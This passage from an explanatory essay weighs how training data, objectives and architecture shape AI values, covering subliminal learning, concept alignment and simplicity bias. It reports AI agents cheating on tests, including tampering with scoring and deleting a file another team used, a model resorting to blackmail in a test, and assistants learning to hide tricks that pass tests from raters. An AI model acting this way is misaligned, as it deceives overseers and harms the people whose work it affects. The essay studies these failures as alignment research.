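| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred more often than chance would explain in every row, so it does not require shared initial weights, contrary to what the earlier experiments had suggested. Sharing them made transfer much stronger in Pythia but gave no advantage in OLMo. In OLMo, 37% of students passed the test when only the initial weights matched, 48% when only the pretraining text matched, and 37% when neither did.

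Tang and colleagues also had students write their own text while the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. With this method, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. The probabilities contain much more information than sampled numbers, including the probability the teacher assigns to the word for its favourite animal.

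These preferences concern animals, trees and colours, and most of the detailed experiments used a model with 160 million weights. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. So it is hard to say how much subliminal learning matters for a value like honesty in a large model.

Even so, the initial weights play a similar role here and in the red-square example. Lists of numbers don't determine which animal a model will prefer, so the initial weights can influence the outcome. But the preference came from the teacher. The experiments don't show that one random start makes a model kinder than another. To test that, researchers would have to repeat all of pretraining and post-training with different seeds and measure each model's values.

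### Does architecture affect values?

None of the experiments described so far trained different architectures on the same data and compared their values. Tang and colleagues paired Pythia with OLMo, but both are transformers. They tested whether a preference could pass between the two models, not which preferences each design tends to form.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of language models become more similar as the models become more capable, even across developers. They suggest that the overlap in training text is the cause. The developers also use broadly similar designs, so this finding, like the convergence between representations, doesn't show that architecture hardly matters.

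A direct test could compare a transformer with a state-space model and with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parallel parts. The experiment would have these steps:

1. Train each architecture on the same text in the same order, with several random seeds.
2. Give every model the same post-training examples and objective.
3. Measure values both with forced choices and with tasks in which cheating pays.
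4. Include situations that the training data leave open, such as whether to be honest or agreeable when the two had always gone together.

The last step matters most because clear examples can outweigh an architecture's bias. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much values vary by chance.

It would also help to train a second set of models with Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI. In their transformer, these documents cut misaligned choices by 36 percentage points. If the documents had a similar effect in every architecture, and the architectures differed by only two or three points, the text would clearly have a stronger influence than the architecture. If the documents worked in transformers but not in state-space models, architecture would be changing what a model learns from the same text.

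Differences in ability would complicate the comparison. After training on the same amount of text, one architecture may understand the scenarios better than another, and a model that misunderstands a rule can appear not to value it. Researchers could compare the models both after equal amounts of training text and when they predict new text equally well. Comparing a diffusion model with an ordinary transformer is harder, because diffusion models produce a passage by repeatedly refining all of it and are usually trained to restore damaged text, so the training objective changes along with the design.

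### Cheating rates in released models

Released models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 of them in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model works as an agent in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

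The table combines figures from Gray Swan, Faisal and InternetUA.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two Google models' cheating rates differ almost as much as those of the best and worst models in the test, so a developer's general approach doesn't determine how often its models cheat. The low rates also show that training a capable language model doesn't inevitably make it cheat often, at least in these scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so the low rates are unlikely to come from training on them.

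The cause of the gap is unclear because Google has not disclosed the full designs or training data of either model. They may differ in architecture, size, pretraining text, fine-tuning examples and objective all at once. If they have the same architecture, then architecture alone doesn't determine how often a model cheats. Architecture could still have an influence, since a model with a different design might have cheated more or less after the same training.

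The rates are also an imperfect measure of values. The agent that deleted the other team's file may not have cared about the other team, or may not have checked whether anyone was using it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

Google could narrow down the cause by running the same scenarios on copies of each model from different stages of training. When its researchers did something similar with the earlier Gemini models, the copies with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning cheated about as often as the released versions. If the same is true of Gemini 3.8 Flash, researchers could look for the cause of its high rate in the text and example conversations it learned from, and then ask whether another architecture would have learned the same thing from them.

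## What the evidence implies for teaching human values to AI systems

In the experiments on language models, changing the training text or examples often changed the values a model expressed, even though the architecture stayed the same. This gives some support to an optimistic argument about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Nobody can value fairness without some idea of what is fair, so an AI system needs human concepts, or close ones, before it can learn human values, as Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. John Wentworth predicted in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that a wide range of networks would learn such concepts just by predicting data. If he is right, the remaining task would be to make a system act on concepts it already has. Some writers think ordinary training already does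 this fairly well, an outcome they call alignment by default.

### Concepts and the values we infer

Rane and colleagues studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches someone act and infers what that person wants. The usual method looks for the rewards that best explain the person's actions, given how the world really works. This goes wrong if the person sees the world differently.

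Suppose Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but she can reach the bakery only by walking through an unlocked building. If she thinks the building is locked, she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows about the shortcut will conclude that she prefers fast food. To avoid this, the observer has to infer Alice's rewards *R* together with her picture of the city *T̃* from the path ζ that she takes:

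*P*(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) ∝ *P*(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) *P*(*R*, *T̃*)

Rane and colleagues tested both methods on simulated walkers in mazes. In the hardest case, the walker reached its preferred goal in one of three mazes because it didn't notice the shortcuts in the other two. The usual method inferred the wrong goal with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one. A hundred people who watched the same paths also took into account what the walker had noticed.

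The observer in this experiment already knew about the shortcuts and only had to work out that the walker didn't. The result therefore shows that an AI system needs a model of the concepts people use, but doesn't need to share them. A doctor, for example, can understand a patient who believes that cold air causes colds without believing it too.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concept Alignment* that an AI system can use the same words as people without having the same concepts. They cite the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and no amount of pointing will show which. They also mention an image classifier that learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. Such a classifier labels wolves correctly in snow but not in a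 zoo in summer.

Two human concepts that agree on familiar cases can also disagree on new ones. Before ventilators, a person whose brain had permanently stopped working soon lost their heartbeat too. Once machines could keep the heart beating, doctors and lawmakers had to decide whether death meant the loss of brain function or the loss of heartbeat. A network trained only on earlier cases could have learned either concept and still matched people's judgments. If advanced AI creates many new situations of this kind, agreement on ordinary cases will be a poor guide to what a system does in them.

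### Natural abstractions

Wentworth expects networks to learn human-like concepts because some summaries of the world are useful to almost any observer. In a box of gas, collisions soon make the positions of individual molecules unpredictable. The energy, volume and number of molecules then contain nearly all the information any observer could use to predict the gas. Wentworth calls summaries like this natural abstractions, and thinks "tree" is another. Whether something is a tree affects things far away from it, but the exact position of each of its cells doesn't.

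*Natural Latents* (2025) makes part of this idea precise. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of the world, such as the left and right halves of the box, and let Λ be a summary, such as the temperature. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- Once an observer knows Λ, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂.
- An observer can work out Λ from either part alone.

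The paper proves that if two observers make the same predictions, these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that one can translate a concept into the other's terms. The observers still have to find out which word refers to which summary.

It is much less clear that moral concepts meet these conditions. People often can't work out what would be fair from hearing one side of a dispute. A community's general standard of fairness meets the conditions better, because many separate disputes reflect it, but standards differ between communities. In 2020 Wentworth gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would contain a simple representation of human values. He has since clarified that he expects the things people care about to be natural abstractions, but is less sure that the values themselves are.

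A comment on *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly research update, objects that some concepts, such as love and humour, depend on the design of the mind that has them. Byrnes's account of laughter, described in Asterisk, shows how this could happen. An innate circuit makes a baby laugh at signs of mild danger when it is otherwise safe, as in tickling, and learning later extends the reaction to jokes. People can then judge a new joke partly by whether it makes them laugh. A language model has no such circuit, so it has to learn what is funny from human writing. That may work well for familiar kinds of joke and badly for new ones.

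The convergence experiments also don't fully support the argument, because capable networks shared mostly broad categories such as "animal", and a value such as fairness depends on much finer distinctions.

### Do human-like similarities make values easier to learn?

A system might learn values faster and more safely if it finds the same things similar as people do. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated the morality of each action from 0 to 100 and judged how similar the actions were to one another. Simple learning agents then had to discover which actions people approved of:

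1. Each agent received a fixed table of similarities between the actions. The tables came from 16 models that turn text into lists of numbers and four versions of GPT.
2. For 1,000 rounds, the agent chose from ten actions, drawn from one half of the list, and received a score close to people's average rating.
3. It then chose among the other 25 actions, without any more feedback.

The similarities matter because the agent has to estimate the score of a new action from the scores of similar ones. Suppose it knows the scores *y*₁ and *y*₂ of two actions whose similarity to each other is *p*, and a new action has similarity *g* to both. In one of the methods that Wynn and colleagues analysed, the estimate is

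*ŷ* = *g*(*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *p*)

Suppose stealing sweets scores −1 and stealing a bicycle −2, on a scale where 0 is neutral, and *p* is 0.5. If the agent rates the similarity of stealing a purse to each of these as 0.6, it predicts −1.2. If it rates the similarity as 0.1, perhaps because the descriptions share few words, it predicts −0.2 and treats the theft as almost harmless.

Agents whose tables were closer to people's judgements did better on the new actions. For morality, closeness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the average score and −0.69 with the number of bad actions, those that people rated below 50. Closeness also correlated with the average score for compassion (0.53), honesty (0.41) and fairness (0.35), but not significantly for the difficulty of an action, one of the study's ten "values".

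Results during the learning phase were mixed. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, agents with more human-like tables chose slightly more bad actions. Wynn and colleagues explain that the extra bad actions scored just below 50, and that these agents chose far fewer of the worst actions.

Comparing tables from different language models doesn't show whether something else about the better models helped, so Wynn and colleagues also moved each table gradually towards people's judgements. Performance improved for every model. They also built a table from description length alone and set a second task in which longer descriptions earned higher scores.

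| Similarities based on | Task | Average score while learning | Bad actions in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's judgements | Morality | 80 | 38 |
| Length | Morality | 44 | 594 |
| People's judgements | Length | 70 | 72 |
| Length | Length | 80 | 31 |

People's similarities were thus especially good for learning people's moral ratings, and not the best choice for every task.

The effect was much weaker in nine language models that played a text version of the game. The correlation between how human-like a model's similarities were and its average score was 0.10. Most of these models chose fewer than one bad action on average, so they had little room to improve. All the ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the US.

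The experiment supports the claim that human-like concepts help a system learn what people value. It can't show that these concepts make a system care about those values, because the agents' only objective was to get high ratings from people. An agent rewarded for low ratings could have used the same table to find the worst actions just as quickly.

### Moving a network's concepts towards people's

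Wynn and colleagues could edit a table of similarities directly, but in a real network the similarities depend on millions or billions of weights. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) changed these similarities by further training. Vision models tend to capture fine similarities, such as those between breeds of dog, better than broad ones. One vision transformer placed lizards near plants and fruit because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

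Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a simple map that adjusted a large vision model's representations to predict which of three pictures people picked as the odd one out. They then used the adjusted model to judge many new triplets, and fine-tuned other models to give the same answers with the same confidence.

When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original models agreed with the majority of people in 36% to 57% of cases, and the fine-tuned models in 66% to 69%. Agreement among people was about 62%. A model can exceed that because it learns the majority's answer, while individuals often differ from the majority. Fine-tuning also moved lizards closer to other animals, and it made the models better at learning a new category from a single labelled picture in 32 of 40 tests.

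Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) noted in a preprint of the same study that this hierarchy of categories appeared in networks whose design contains no such hierarchy, so the architecture had never excluded it. But choosing more natural pictures was not enough to produce it. Models trained on Ecoset, a collection meant to reflect the natural environment, had severe difficulty matching people's judgements.

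If the method also works for moral concepts, developers could use it to bring a model's idea of harm closer to people's before teaching it to avoid harm. Training toward the majority's answer would be more controversial for these concepts. Most people agree that a lizard is an animal, but some see taxes as similar to theft and others as similar to sharing. Training on the average answer would hide that disagreement without resolving it.

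### From knowing values to acting on them

Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) argues that language models acquire both concepts and a "normative prior" from human text. This prior is a tendency towards responses that people would consider appropriate, and it develops because a model has to learn what a promise commits someone to and when an excuse is reasonable in order to predict text well. On this view, post-training only has to select among tendencies the model already has.

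A March 2026 study compared language models before and after post-training on how well they predicted thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In games with several rounds, the models with only pretraining were the better predictors in nearly ten times as many cases as the post-trained models. In single-round games, the post-trained models did better. This fits the idea that pretraining supplies a wide range of human behaviour and post-training narrows it.

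But a system can predict a kind of behaviour without preferring it. The essay acknowledges this, comparing the model to an actor who can play a saint or a villain equally well, but argues that such a model has still learned the structure that makes post-training work. That is plausible, but it shows only that the concepts are available. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, a few thousand examples of insecure code were enough to make a model use its knowledge of harm to behave harmfully.

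Human text also teaches models tendencies that nobody wants in an assistant. Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds to desperation, and strengthening it made the model more likely to resort to blackmail in a test. Anthropic traced such patterns largely to pretraining. Cosmos Institute accepts this, and says that models "inherit all of us".

The researcher Garriga-Alonso argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that AI systems already largely try to do what people intend. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports one reason for this optimism, that developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, likewise argues that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models.

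This works only for mistakes that developers notice. Wentworth warned in 2020 that if people try many systems and keep the ones that seem to do what they want, they will also select systems that only appear to do it.

### "Helpful" or "approved of by the rater"

Suppose a developer wants a helpful assistant and trains it to produce answers that a human rater prefers. A user asks the assistant to repair a program that fails three tests. The assistant can fix two faults but not the third. It can admit this, or it can add a trick that makes the third test pass without repairing the fault.

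| Comparison the rater sees | Answer that "be helpful" favours | Answer that "be approved of" favours |
|---|---|---|
| A working repair and a broken one | The working repair | The working repair |
| An honest partial repair and an obvious trick | The honest repair | The honest repair |
| An honest partial repair and a well-hidden trick | The honest repair | The trick |

Comparisons like those in the top two rows leave the prior odds between the rules unchanged, however many there are. Comparisons like the one in the bottom row shift the odds toward the wrong rule, "be approved of", because the rater prefers the trick. Collecting more ratings of the same kind shifts the odds further that way.

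In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use a formula that shows when a learner will prefer a simpler rule to one that fits better. For an ideal Bayesian learner with *n* examples, the log odds of rule *u* over rule *v* are approximately

(ℓ(*v*) − ℓ(*u*)) × *n* + (λ(*v*) − λ(*u*)) × log *n*

Here ℓ is a rule's average error on the data and λ measures its complexity. As the amount of data increases, the term for fit grows faster than the term for complexity, so a simpler but less accurate rule can be favored at first and later replaced by a more accurate one.

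Let *u* be "be helpful" and *v* be "be approved of". Suppose the rater misses a hidden trick in one comparison in a thousand, and "be approved of" makes the resulting choice 2.7 times as probable as "be helpful" does. The average error of "be helpful" is then about 0.001 higher. Suppose also that pretraining has already given the model a concept of helpfulness, while predicting the rater's blind spots requires something new, so λ is 5 higher for "be approved of". Then "be helpful" has the advantage up to about 55,000 examples, and "be approved of" has it after that.

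Wentworth described the same window without the formula. The data must be good enough to direct the system to its concept of human values, but too noisy for it to learn how people produced the ratings. He doubted such a window always exists. Assuming the network already had a simple representation of human values, he gave this path a 10% to 20% chance of success, and the whole route to alignment by default about a 10% chance.

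A bias towards simplicity can also work against the developer. If "agree with the user" is simpler than "be helpful" and also fits the ratings better, the learner will favour it however many examples it has. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry most about a related case, in which the right behaviour fits the data best but a simpler shortcut fits almost as well. With too few examples, the learner then favours the shortcut.

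Real training differs from this ideal. A commenter on *The Plan* points out that gradient-based training explores only nearby weights, so it may never find a rule whose parts are useless until all are in place. But in one experiment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite, small transformers first approached a simple general solution and later moved to a more complex one that memorised the training tasks. If assistants behave similarly, long training on the same raters could turn a helpful model into one that exploits their mistakes.

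### Changing the data, the objective or the architecture

The most direct way to separate "helpful" from "approved of" is to change the data. Engineers with more time could run hidden tests on some of the repaired programs and correct the ratings. Each correction favours "be helpful" over "be approved of". But engineers can correct only for the flaws they can find, so the model may still learn to be approved of by careful engineers.

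Training data can also include reasons. *Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some cases with especially high stakes. A reason can cover cases that no example does. If a model learns that users want a program to work after the tests are over, it can infer that a hidden trick to pass them is wrong, even if no rater caught one. But the model might also learn to give the reasons without acting on them. The constitution generally puts human oversight ahead of Claude's other aims because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

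Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that developers cannot predict the effect of such documents well. Most current alignment methods work by shaping the training data, but nobody understands in detail how the data shape a network's internal structure, or how that structure determines what the network does in new situations. The researchers call for better methods of reading that structure and for "patterning", which means choosing data to produce a known structure. They acknowledge that trial and error may be enough, but compare it to the tinkering that worked for early steam engines until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and engineers needed thermodynamics.

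Changing the objective can alter what a model learns from the same data, as it did in the experiment on opinions about immigration. A developer could reward the assistant if the repaired program still works a month later, instead of rewarding immediate approval. This would penalise many hidden tricks, but it is slow, and some programs fail for reasons unrelated to the repair.

Byrnes wants to engineer the source of reward. According to Asterisk, he expects researchers to move from language models to systems that learn continuously, as brains do, and get their rewards from an artificial steering subsystem. Knowing which innate signals make people care about one another could then help engineers design rewards that produce similar motives. Researchers could look for these signals by comparing related species with different social instincts.

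AI systems' recent achievements in mathematics make it harder to argue that language models are close to their limits. Asterisk notes that Byrnes's theory has little to offer if language models are sufficient. It also cautions that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not transfer to a superintelligent system. A brain-like reward would also have a proxy problem. Just as people can look away from a friend's suffering, a system rewarded when users seem content could learn to avoid finding out that they aren't.

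Changing the architecture is a less direct way to choose between the two rules. If the design gives the assistant no information about who will rate its answer, it cannot learn to flatter a particular rater. But it also can't adapt an explanation to a beginner, and it can still exploit mistakes that most raters make. A design that merely favours one rule would be useful only if engineers knew which one, and researchers have so far measured simplicity bias on much simpler functions than "be helpful".

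Architecture could help more by making a system's concepts and goals easier to find and change. In *The Plan*, Wentworth hopes to find a suitable target among an AI system's internal concepts and then redirect the system's search for good actions towards it. This requires a system with a distinct search process and a goal that engineers can replace. A network's behaviour may instead come from thousands of separate habits, with no goal stored in any single place. Engineers could try to design a system with a separate search process and goal, but they would still have to choose which concept to use as the goal. A system directed at "approved of by the rater" would pursue approval just as reliably as one directed at "helpful" would pursue helpfulness.
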